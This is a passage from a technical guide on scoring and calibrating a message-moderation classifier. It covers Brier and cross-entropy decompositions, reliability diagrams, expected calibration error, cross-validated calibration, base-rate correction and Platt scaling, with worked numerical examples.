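- calibration error: 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.05)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.0040

and the Brier score is

uncertainty − resolution + calibration error = 0.1344 − 0.0484 + 0.0040 = 0.0900.

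Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the classifier can't change it. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups are from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Calibration error, which many texts call reliability, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

The split follows from the equation used to show that the Brier score is proper. For a group with probability P and observed frequency o, the mean squared error is (P − o)² + o(1 − o). The average of (P − o)² over all documents is the calibration error. The average of o(1 − o) is 0.0860, which equals the uncertainty minus the resolution, where the resolution is the variance of the observed frequencies between groups.

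Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, offers a simpler way to get the same numbers. The evaluator scores the documents three times, with the stated probabilities, with the observed frequencies in their place, and with the base rate for every document:

| Probabilities used | Brier score | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| As stated (0.1 and 0.7) | 0.0900 | 0.3113 |
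| Observed frequencies (0.05 and 0.60) | 0.0860 | 0.2934 |
| Base rate (0.16 for all) | 0.1344 | 0.4397 |

The calibration error is the stated score minus the recalibrated one, and the resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated one. This works for cross-entropy too, giving a calibration error of 0.0179 and a resolution of 0.1463. Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits this way and that neither part is ever negative.

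Recalibrating the probabilities would therefore lower the Brier score on these 100 documents by at most 0.0040, less than a twentieth of the total. The gain would probably be smaller on new documents, because the frequencies 0.05 and 0.60 come from these same 100 documents. A much lower Brier score would require a classifier that better separates positive from negative documents.

A lower score doesn't always mean better calibration. The base-rate forecaster in the table has no calibration error, but its Brier score of 0.1344 is much worse than the classifier's 0.0900. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a model with worse calibration can still have a lower Brier score if its discrimination is much better.

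Better calibration can also outweigh worse ranking. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict the risk of breast cancer. A tree-based model ranked patients worse than a logistic regression did, with an AUROC of 0.574 against 0.606, but its cross-entropy loss was slightly lower because it was much better calibrated. Bröcker notes that when neither forecaster is calibrated, nobody can tell in advance which one will do better on a proper score, even if one of them has strictly more information.

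### Comparing a score with the base rate

When violations are rare, a forecaster can get a small Brier score without reading the messages. At a base rate of 5%, a forecaster that gives every message a probability of 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.1985 nats. At the messaging service's base rate of 2%, giving every message 0.02 yields a Brier score of 0.0196 and a loss of 0.0980 nats. A vendor who advertises a Brier score of 0.02 for such a stream has therefore not shown that its classifier does better than this constant forecast.

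A skill score corrects for this by comparing the classifier with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (classifier's score / reference's score).

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse. With the base rate as the reference, the classifier in the 100-document example has a Brier skill of 1 − 0.0900/0.1344 = 0.33 and a cross-entropy skill of 1 − 0.3113/0.4397 = 0.29.

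Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast people would otherwise use, and that the long-run base rate is often too easy to beat. If fraud is twice as common on weekends, a forecast based only on the day of the week will beat the overall base rate. A service considering replacing its classifier should use the current classifier's probabilities as the reference.

Skill scores make a single figure easier to interpret, but comparing them across datasets is still risky because the best attainable Brier score depends on how predictable the cases are. Hoessly simulated patients from two fitted models, one for osteoporosis (7% of people in the data) and one for smoking (26%). When every person's probability was exactly right, the median Brier score was 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking. Adding 0.1 to every osteoporosis probability raised that score only to 0.064, still far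 below the score of the perfect smoking forecasts. A classifier that scores close to the base-rate forecaster may also be doing as well as possible, if the messages contain little evidence either way.

### Which decisions the scores average over

Both measures are averages of the losses from decisions, taken over many possible costs. To see this, leave out the reviewers, so that the service can only pass or act. Scale the costs so that a wrongful action costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes c the best cut-off. A harmless message with probability p leads to a wrongful action at every cut-off below p. Its loss, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, is

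∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

A violation given probability p is missed at every cut-off above p, and its average loss is (1 − p)²/2. This is half of what it adds to the Brier score, and the same ratio holds for a non-violation. The Brier score is therefore twice the average decision loss when all cut-offs count equally. Flores and colleagues trace this result to work from 1966. Cross-entropy adds up the same losses but weights each cut-off c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a cut-off of 0.5, 21 at 0.05 and about 1,000 at 0.001.

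The messaging service makes decisions at only two cut-offs, 0.05 and 0.80. It reviews every message in between, so an estimate of 0.6 for a message with a true probability of 0.3 does no harm. But 75% of the Brier score's weight falls on cut-offs inside the review band. Cross-entropy puts more weight near 0.05 than the Brier score does, but it puts even more on cut-offs closer to 0 and 1, which the service doesn't use.

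A classifier can therefore have a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster and still send reviewers far too many messages. Suppose 0.1 is added to every calibrated probability in the example week's five groups of messages, with a ceiling of 0.999. All the messages that the service used to pass now lie above 0.05, so reviewers receive 9,900 messages. The weekly cost rises from 725 to 9,925, far more than the 4,000 for passing everything. The Brier score rises from 0.0070 to 0.0169, which is still better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.0196. Cross-entropy does reveal the fault, rising from 0.031 to 0.126, which is worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.098.

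Both measures also change little when the fault is at the other end of the band, as in the earlier example of 100 messages scored at 0.85, of which only 60 were violations. Acting on those messages without review cost twice as much as reviewing them, but over 10,000 messages the error adds only about 0.0006 to the Brier score and 0.0018 to the cross-entropy loss, increases too small to notice.

Flores and colleagues propose limiting the average to a plausible range of cut-offs. For the Brier score, the evaluator moves every probability outside the range to the nearest end of it, computes the score, and subtracts the score that the true labels would get after the same treatment. They applied this to breast cancer data. Under the guidelines, a preventive drug becomes worthwhile at a risk somewhere between 1.66% and 3%. A model they had adapted to a 2% threshold had a much worse overall Brier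 score than the standard version (0.0415 against 0.0263). Within the range that doctors use, it was the best of the four models, with a limited score of 0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others.

The messaging service could do the same around its lower threshold. If a review might cost from 0.6 to 1.6, the lower threshold lies between 0.03 and 0.08, and the service can compare classifiers over that range. It needs a separate range for the upper threshold.

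Evaluations often omit even the standard Brier score and cross-entropy loss. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences and AUROC at the third, while fewer than 15% of the papers reported proper scores such as the Brier score or cross-entropy loss. Buyers of a classifier may have to ask for the probabilities and labels and compute the scores themselves.

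### Reliability diagrams

The direct way to check calibration is to group messages with similar probabilities and count the violations in each group. A reliability diagram plots each group's average probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency of violations on the vertical axis. The probabilities are calibrated for groups on the diagonal and too high for groups below it. Both groups in the 100-document example fall below the diagonal.

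An even simpler first check is to compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of positive documents. The probabilities of the 100 documents add up to 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.7 = 22, but only 16 documents are positive, so the classifier overestimates on average. Matching totals would not prove calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In one of Hoessly's simulations, adding 0.1 to every probability raised the median Brier score from 0.166 to 0.176. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at random had the same effect on the Brier score but left the average probability correct.

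Silva Filho and colleagues advise against plotting each point at the centre of its group's range. Doing so can make a calibrated classifier appear to be off by as much as half the width of the range if the probabilities in the group are bunched at one end. They also describe two common ways to form the groups, or bins: giving each the same width or giving each the same number of cases.

Neither equal-width bins nor equal-count bins work well for the messaging service. With ten bins of equal width, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so it holds 9,700 of the 10,000 messages and has the threshold of 0.05 in its middle. With ten bins of 1,000 messages each, nine contain only messages at 0.002, and the last contains everything from 0.01 to 0.95. The service should choose its own bins so that some of them end at a threshold, for instance 0.03 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.08, 0.70 to 0.80 and 0.80 to 0.90. If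 more than 5% of the messages between 0.03 and 0.05 are violations, the service is passing messages that it should review.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |average probability in bin k − observed frequency in bin k|.

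For the 100 documents, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Murphy's calibration error for the same documents is 0.0040, but the two figures aren't comparable because Murphy's measure squares the gaps. ECE isn't a proper score, and a forecaster that always states the base rate gets a perfect 0. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it together with a proper score.

An average over bins can miss serious errors. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that one wildly wrong prediction may hardly change the average, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the messages in the lowest bin get 0.03 and half get 0.09, and 6% of each half are violations. The average probability and the observed frequency are both 0.06, so the gap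 is zero. Yet the service passes the messages given 0.03 at an expected cost of 1.2 each, when a review would cost 1.

The result also depends on the number of bins. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), using few bins biases the estimate, while using many leaves few cases in each bin and makes the estimate noisy. Bins with equal numbers of cases tend to be less biased than bins of equal width. The effect of the number of bins varies with the data. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model stated its confidence mostly as 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in the edge of a bin moved many answers. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label the parts of an image. It found only small changes for most methods between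 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with several numbers of bins to see whether the conclusion changes.

Binning also stops Murphy's three parts from adding up to the Brier score when the probabilities within a bin vary. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific Ocean would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than that. Siegert's method of subtracting one score from another avoids this problem, because its parts always add up to the score of the original probabilities.

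Some researchers replace the bins with a fitted curve that estimates the observed frequency at each probability. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that, for the average absolute gap, the curve only has to be on the correct side of each stated probability, indicating whether it is too high or too low. But a curve also relies on assumptions about how frequencies change with the score. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that no method can guarantee a good estimate of a squared-gap version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions.

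### Allowing for chance

ECE is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because chance moves the observed frequencies above or below the predicted probabilities, and both count as error. If the predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 had been exactly right for the 100 documents, the ECE would still have averaged about 0.04, not much below the measured 0.06.

Silva Filho and colleagues describe consistency resampling, which shows how large the gaps would be by chance alone. The evaluator draws a new sample from the stated probabilities, simulates outcomes as though those probabilities were correct, and plots the reliability diagram. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows what a calibrated classifier could produce. Only points outside that spread are good evidence of bad calibration.

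A bootstrap interval shows how precise a score is. The evaluator randomly draws as many messages as the sample contains, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator should draw the same messages for both and form an interval for the difference between their scores. This removes the variation caused by some samples containing harder messages than others. Bootstrapping doesn't remove ECE's upward bias, so an interval for ECE that excludes zero doesn't prove bad calibration.

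Brier scores can vary a lot by chance in small samples. With 300 simulated cases, Hoessly's perfect osteoporosis forecasts had Brier scores from 0.037 to 0.074 in 95% of runs. When the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, perfect forecasts scored worse in about 6% of runs than predicting the sample's base rate for every case.

For a single bin, a standard binomial interval is enough. The 12 positives among the 20 documents at 0.7 are compatible with a true frequency between about 36% and 81%, and the 4 among the 80 at 0.1 are compatible with a true frequency between about 1% and 12%. Both intervals include the stated probability, so these 100 documents don't show that the classifier is miscalibrated. The bootstrap fails for a bin with no violations, because every new sample also has none and the interval has zero width. If an expert finds no violations among 300 messages, the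 true rate could still be 1%, since a 1% rate would give that result about one time in twenty.

### Groups whose errors cancel

A classifier can pass all these checks on the whole stream and still be wrong about every group within it. Suppose the service gives each of 100 English and 100 Spanish messages a probability of 0.3, and that 10% of the English messages and 50% of the Spanish ones are violations. That makes 60 violations among 200 messages, or 30%, so the point lies on the diagonal and the gap is zero.

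At the usual thresholds this does no harm, because messages at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all go to a reviewer. But it wastes reviews when reviewers are scarce. With a penalty of 3 per review, the review band runs from 0.15 to 0.40, and all 200 messages are still in it. Passing the English messages would bring an average penalty of only 2 each, and acting on the Spanish ones only 2.5, so none of them is worth reviewing. Near a threshold, even small differences matter. If English and Spanish messages all get 0.04 but their true rates are 0.01 and 0.07, respectively, the service passes Spanish messages that it should review.

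Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call the resulting loss the grouping term. Their example is a classifier that gives every case a probability of 0.5, when the true probability is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the grouping term adds 0.16 to its Brier score. For the English and Spanish messages at 0.3, the term is 0.04, so their Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17 if each language got its own correct probability.

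Recalibrating the score can't remove this loss. Any curve that takes only the score as its input gives both languages the same new probability, because they start with the same score. The service has to use more information, for example by fitting a separate curve for each language or by giving the classifier the language as an input.

To find such groups, the service has to check each one separately, with its own reliability diagram and counts near the thresholds. Language is an obvious place to start. Message length is also worth checking, because some classifiers give more extreme probabilities to longer documents. Smaller groups need more labels than a random sample usually provides, so the service may have to draw extra messages from them. For groups that nobody has thought of, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a more powerful model as a reference. If that model gives very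 different probabilities to messages with the same calibrated score, and the labels confirm the difference, the score is missing information that the service could use.

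## Getting scores on unseen documents by cross-validation

The service needs scores for labelled messages to fit a map from scores to probabilities, and those messages should not come from the classifier's training data. A classifier usually separates its training documents better than new ones. A map fitted to training scores therefore gives probabilities that are too close to 0 and 1, as scikit-learn's user guide explains.

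Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) write in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* that in the extreme case where every positive training document scores above every negative one, the fitted curve becomes "just a 0,1 function", a step from 0 to 1.

Suppose all the violations in the training data score above 1 and all the harmless messages score below −1. The map then gives almost every new message a probability near 0 or 1, so the review band is nearly empty. If 100 new messages score above 1 and only 70 are violations, the service removes all 100 without review.

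The harm from calibrating on the training data depends on how closely the classifier fits that data. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) reused the training data for calibration and found no noticeable overfitting. But in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023), which tested networks that predict quantities instead of classes, calibration maps fitted on held-out data gave significantly better calibration. A large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand messages can fit nearly all of them perfectly, so a service that uses one will probably need cross-validation.

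### One split or several folds

The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on some of the labelled messages and fit the map to its scores on the rest, which form the calibration set. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained each classifier on 4,000 cases and calibrated it on another 1,000. Platt's *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* suggests holding out 30% of the data as one option.

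Suppose the service's experts label 5,000 randomly chosen messages and find 100 violations. To reduce the computation needed for training, the service keeps all 100 violations but only 1,900 of the 4,900 harmless messages, chosen at random. The resulting 2,000 labelled messages have a base rate of 5%, compared with 2% in the stream, and the service has to correct for this difference later.

Holding out 30% of the 2,000 messages leaves 1,400 for training, with only 70 violations, and 600 for the map, with only 30. A map needs less data than a classifier because it has only one input, the score. *Binary Classifier Calibration* found about 1,000 cases sufficient, but at a base rate of 5%, 1,000 messages contain only 50 violations, so the total can be misleading. *CalArena* (2026) notes that calibration sets are usually much smaller than training sets, which is why most calibration methods use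 simple maps.

Cross-validation lets the service use every message for both purposes. With five folds, it

1. divides the 2,000 messages into five folds of 400
2. trains a classifier on four folds, or 1,600 messages, and uses it to score the 400 in the fifth
3. repeats this for each of the other folds, training a new classifier each time.

The service now has 2,000 out-of-fold scores, each from a classifier whose training data did not include that message.

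Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, used 200 labelled cases of artificial data to compare three ways of fitting a flexible decision tree and a second model that corrected the tree's probabilities. When both models used the same cases, the calibration error was 0.332. Giving each model half the cases reduced it to 0.096, and five-fold cross-validation reduced it to 0.076. Most of the gain came from correcting the tree's probabilities on cases it had not been fitted to. The extra gain from cross-validation was smaller than the variation between runs of the split method.

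Cross-validation made a larger difference in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (2018), which used 50,000 labelled images. Without calibration, a network trained on all of them had a cross-entropy loss of 0.370. Training on 40,000 and calibrating on the other 10,000 lowered it to 0.363, even with a fifth less training data. Calibrating by cross-validation and then retraining on all 50,000 images lowered it to 0.329.

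More folds give each classifier more training data but take longer. With ten folds, each classifier would train on 1,800 messages. Leave-one-out, another of Platt's options, would require 2,000 training runs. When there is very little data, *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) suggests repeating the random division many times to produce more scores. This makes the scores depend less on any single division, but it adds no new violations.

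### One map or five

After cross-validation, the service has five classifiers and needs a way to score new messages. The widely used scikit-learn class *CalibratedClassifierCV* offers two procedures for this.

With the setting ensemble=False, the service fits one map to all 2,000 out-of-fold scores. It then trains a sixth classifier on all 2,000 messages and uses only this classifier and the map from then on.

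With ensemble=True, the service keeps all five classifiers and fits a separate map for each, using the 400 scores that the classifier gave to its held-out fold. The service runs each new message through all five pairs of classifier and map, then averages the five probabilities. scikit-learn does this by default unless the user supplies a trained classifier marked as fixed.

| | Single 70/30 split | One map (ensemble=False) | Five pairs (ensemble=True) |
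|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Training messages for each classifier in use | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Violations available to each map | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Classifier runs per week (10,000 messages) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The single map's weakness is a small mismatch: it comes from the scores of five classifiers trained on 1,600 messages each, but the service applies it to a sixth trained on 2,000. If the sixth classifier's scores are more spread out without being more accurate, the probabilities are too extreme. *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* notes this problem but still reports good results with five folds. The service can check for a mismatch without new labels by running all six classifiers on the same few thousand recent messages and comparing their score distributions.

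The five pairs avoid this mismatch because each map is used with its own classifier. According to scikit-learn's guide, the average of their probabilities should be well calibrated and slightly more accurate than a single classifier. But *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* cautions that its guarantee for cross-validated calibration error does not cover a single map made by combining the maps from separate folds. Each map in the example depends on only 20 violations, and one unusual map can change a decision. If four pairs give a message 0.03 and the fifth gives it 0.20, the average is 0.064 and the message goes to a reviewer.

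Five pairs are practical for a small classifier that runs in milliseconds. With a large fine-tuned language model, the service would have to store five models and run all of them on every message. A single map requires six training runs, but the service then runs only one model per message. If six training runs take too much compute, the service can use a single split, preferably with more than 30 violations in the calibration set.

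A service that buys a trained classifier, or gives a language model instructions without training it, doesn't need folds to get unseen scores. It can put all its labelled messages in the calibration set, except any that appear as examples in the instructions or that staff used to choose the wording.

### Forming the folds

If the service divides the 2,000 messages purely at random, each fold will usually contain between 12 and 28 violations. Stratification divides the violations and the harmless messages separately, so each fold gets 20 violations and 380 harmless messages. scikit-learn does this by default for classification.

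Stratification matters most when violations are very scarce, because a fold may otherwise contain none, leaving its map no violations to be fitted to. If all the violations fall in one of five folds, the classifier trained on the other four has no examples of them, and scikit-learn sets its probability of a violation to 0. A message that the other four pairs score at 0.90 would then get an average of 0.72 and go to review instead of being removed.

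Random folds, even stratified ones, are suitable only if the messages are independent. Suppose a fraudster sends the same text to 50 people and changes only the names. Each classifier will train on about 40 of the copies and easily recognise the other 10. The scores for those 10 are out-of-fold, but they don't show how the classifier handles a new fraud. The map will therefore be overconfident, much as if the service had fitted it to training scores. This is an example of data leakage, in which information from the held-out documents reaches the training process.

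To prevent this leak, the service should put all near-copies of a message in the same fold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) did so with repeated prompts and texts in its moderation tasks. The folds may then differ slightly in size and number of violations, but that is a minor disadvantage. scikit-learn's default split ignores such groups, so the user has to supply the folds.

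Messages by one author can also leak information if they appear in both the training and test data, because a classifier may recognise the person's style or favourite topics. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, cites research in which dividing posts without regard to author inflated performance by 5 to 10 percentage points in authorship tasks. Utsa therefore divided 286,994 Reddit posts by author, with 70% of the authors for training and 15% each for validation and testing. But the posts in the comparison group, half of the total, had no consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how the division could have kept their authors apart.

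Whether the service should separate senders depends on whose messages the classifier will score in use. If most fraud comes from new accounts, all messages from one account should go in the same fold. If the same businesses write every week, the classifier will have trained on some of their earlier messages, so separating senders makes the test harder than the real task.

Random folds also mix periods. If a classifier trains on June's messages and then scores those from May, its training data may include examples of a fraud that first appeared in May, which would not have been available when the May messages arrived. With six months of labels, the service could train on January to April, fit the map on May and test on June, but this uses fewer messages for each step than cross-validation. A compromise is to cross-validate on January to May and keep June for the final test.

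### Testing the whole procedure

Each out-of-fold score comes from a classifier that was not trained on that message. However, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that a map fitted to these scores has used every labelled outcome, so a fair test needs messages that were used neither to train the classifier nor to fit the map. If the service calculates the Brier score of the calibrated probabilities on the same 2,000 messages, the result will be too favourable. The bias is small for a simple map and larger for a flexible one.

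Cross-validating the calibration map as well is an improvement that takes little compute. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits the map on four folds and applies it to the fifth, so that every item gets a probability from a map fitted without it. This is enough to separate fitting from testing when the classifier is already trained. With out-of-fold scores, the fifth fold still has some influence on the map, because the classifiers that scored the other four folds trained on messages in the fifth.

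The strictest test is nested cross-validation, which puts the whole procedure inside an outer loop. For the 2,000 messages, the service would

1. set aside one fold of 400 messages
2. divide the other 1,600 into five inner folds of 320 and obtain out-of-fold scores for them
3. fit the map to those 1,600 scores and train a classifier on all 1,600 messages
4. use this classifier and map to give probabilities to the 400 messages set aside
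5. repeat the procedure for each of the other outer folds.

This takes 30 training runs, plus six more to build the final system from all 2,000 messages. Cross-validation lets the service test its procedure on all 100 violations, whereas a single test set of 400 messages would contain 20. The result describes how well the procedure works rather than how well the exact classifier that goes into use performs.

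Every choice that depends on labels should be made inside the cross-validation loop. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, by Cawley and Talbot, shows that choosing between models can overfit the data. If a team tries 20 versions of a classifier and reports the best one's score on the same data used to choose it, part of that score is luck. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, followed this rule closely. Within each outer fold, the researchers obtained scores using three inner folds, fitted a Platt curve and chose the decision threshold without using the labels of the outer test cases.

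With a large fine-tuned model, 30 training runs usually cost too much, so a single untouched test set is more practical. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* uses three separate pools of data, for training, choosing thresholds and testing. A team that splits its data this way should use the test set only once, after it has made all its choices.

Fitting even a small part of the system on test data can be misleading. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) trained a model to combine the outputs of several image classifiers. The combining model reached 97.5% accuracy when it was trained and tested on different folds of the test set. The folds kept duplicates and images of the same patient together, so no image influenced its own prediction. But the test images differed from the training images in some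 general way, and the combining model had adapted to that difference. It gave no significant benefit when it was trained on validation data, as it would be in practice.

### Several experts, one message

All these methods treat the labels as correct, and labeling errors matter most when violations are rare. If the experts had wrongly marked 1% of the 4,900 harmless messages as violations, the service would have 49 false violations alongside the 100 real ones, so a third of the messages marked as violations would be harmless. A second expert should therefore check every message marked as a violation and a sample of the others.

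Sometimes the experts disagree because the message is borderline. If two of three experts call a message a violation, recording the majority verdict, 1, hides the disagreement. The service can instead replace the label in the cross-entropy formula with the share of votes, 2/3. The loss for this message is then lowest at a probability of 2/3. The fitting algorithm in Lin, Lin and Weng's *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* can handle vote shares because it already works with targets between 0 and 1, which Platt introduced to reduce overfitting.

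A map fitted this way estimates the chance that a randomly chosen expert would call the message a violation, which is the right quantity if one reviewer has the final say. It is the wrong quantity if a panel of three decides by majority. If each expert independently has a 2/3 chance of voting "violation", the majority does so 74% of the time, and if each has a 20% chance, the majority does so about 10% of the time. A service whose panel has the final say should use the panel's verdicts as its labels.

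If the software accepts only 0 or 1 as a label, the service can enter the message twice, as a violation with a weight of 2/3 and as a harmless message with a weight of 1/3. Both entries have to be in the same fold because they have the same text.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Labelled samples often contain a larger share of positives than the stream, because experts would otherwise spend nearly all their time on harmless messages. Probabilities fitted to such a sample are too high for the stream. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explain in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that these probabilities depend on the sample's base rate.

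The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a message is a violation, p/(1 − p), are the product of two factors. One is how much more common its score is among violations than among harmless messages, and the other is the odds given by the base rate. Only the second factor changes, so

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate).

In a balanced sample, where half the messages are violations, the odds at the base rate are 1. A message with a probability of 0.5 also has odds of 1. At a base rate of 5%, its odds become 5/95, which is a probability of 0.05. High probabilities change a great deal too:

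| Probability in a balanced sample | At a base rate of 5% | At a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

If the service fitted its map to a balanced sample and skipped the correction, it would remove messages at 0.99 that should go to a reviewer.

The service's actual sample has a base rate of 5%, so correcting to 2% multiplies the odds by (2/98)/(5/95), or 0.39, which is also the share of harmless messages it kept (1,900 out of 4,900). A probability of 0.10 becomes 0.04, and the service passes the message instead of reviewing it. A probability of 0.85 becomes 0.69, so the message goes to a reviewer. The service could avoid the correction by scoring the 3,000 harmless messages it left out and adding them to the calibration set.

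The correction doesn't fix miscalibrated probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size, so odds that were twice as high as they should be are still twice as high after the correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) therefore stresses that overconfident probabilities need calibration too.

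The formula also assumes that the proportions of violations and harmless messages have changed, but the kinds of messages within each class have not. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, call this label shift. The assumption holds here because the service chose the harmless messages at random. It would fail if the service had collected messages that an older filter had flagged, because the harmless ones would look more like fraud than ordinary harmless messages do.

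In that case, the service can weight each labelled message by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the experts labelled every flagged message and one in 50 unflagged messages, each labelled unflagged message counts 50 times when the service fits the map. This only works if the experts labelled some unflagged messages.

When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues' method estimates it from unlabelled messages, without retraining the classifier. The method relies on calibrated probabilities, and Alexandari and colleagues found it hard to beat once they had calibrated the classifier well.

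### Which score to record

The score to record depends on the model:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SVM | Signed distance from the boundary (the margin) |
| Neural network, including a fine-tuned language model | Logit for "violation" minus logit for "harmless" |
| Model that returns only a probability p | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Language model that answers "yes" or "no" and gives token probabilities | ln P(yes) − ln P(no) |
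| Language model that returns only text | The probability it states |

Logits are the raw outputs that a neural network converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so the middle three rows of the table are on the same scale. This scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by about 0.01, but their log odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

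The scale of the scores can affect how well the calibration map works. *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* tested a flexible curve on naive Bayes probabilities, which are often extremely close to 0 or 1. The curve did worse than a method that uses only the order of the scores when it was fitted directly to the probabilities, but it did better after a transformation similar to log odds. When scikit-learn fits a Platt curve, it automatically converts a classifier's probabilities to logits, or uses the margin if the classifier doesn't produce probabilities.

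A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, and some interfaces report the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a model, asked whether a message breaks the rule, gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20 together. The score is ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75 for "yes" when only the two answers count. Before computing the score, the service should add together the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes". It should also check that the interface reports both answers, since some list only the few most likely tokens.

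If the model returns only text, the service can, as a last resort, ask it to state a probability. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so thousands of messages may share a score, and no calibration map can separate them. Stated probabilities can also fail badly when used to make automatic decisions. Whichever score the service chooses, it has to use the same model version and instructions for the calibration set and the live stream, because changing either can shift the scores.

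## Fitting a Platt curve

With a score and a label for each of its 2,000 messages, the service can fit the map from scores to probabilities. In Platt scaling, a message with score f gets the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)),

where A and B are two numbers chosen to suit the labelled messages. A is negative when higher scores go with more violations. The curve is then S-shaped, with values near 0 for very low scores and near 1 for very high ones. An equivalent formula is

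ln(p / (1 − p)) = −Af − B,

so the log odds of a violation form a straight line when plotted against the score. Platt scaling works well if the true log odds are close to a straight line.

### Why a straight line is plausible

By Bayes' theorem, the log odds that a message with score f is a violation are

ln(base rate / (1 − base rate)) + ln(density of f among violations / density of f among harmless messages),

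where the density measures how common scores close to f are. Two simple assumptions about the densities make this a straight line.

One is that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with means m₁ for violations and m₀ for harmless messages and the same variance v. The terms in f² cancel, which leaves

- A = −(m₁ − m₀) / v
- B = (m₁² − m₀²) / (2v) − ln(base rate / (1 − base rate)).

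Suppose violations score 0.3 on average, harmless messages −3.7, and the variance is 2 in both classes. At the stream's base rate of 2%, A is −2 and B is about 0.5.

*Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* starts from the other assumption, because the SVM scores that Platt examined looked far from normal, with densities that seemed to fall off exponentially. If the density of violations falls towards low scores in proportion to exp(af), and the density of harmless messages falls towards high scores in proportion to exp(−bf), their ratio is proportional to exp((a + b)f). The log odds are then again a straight line in f, with A = −(a + b). The assumption matters mainly where the two classes overlap, since messages far from the overlap get probabilities near 0 or 1 anyway.

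The base rate affects only B. In the service's labelled sample, where 5% of messages are violations, the same normal distributions would give A = −2 and B = −0.46. Correcting for the stream's 2% base rate adds 0.95 to B.

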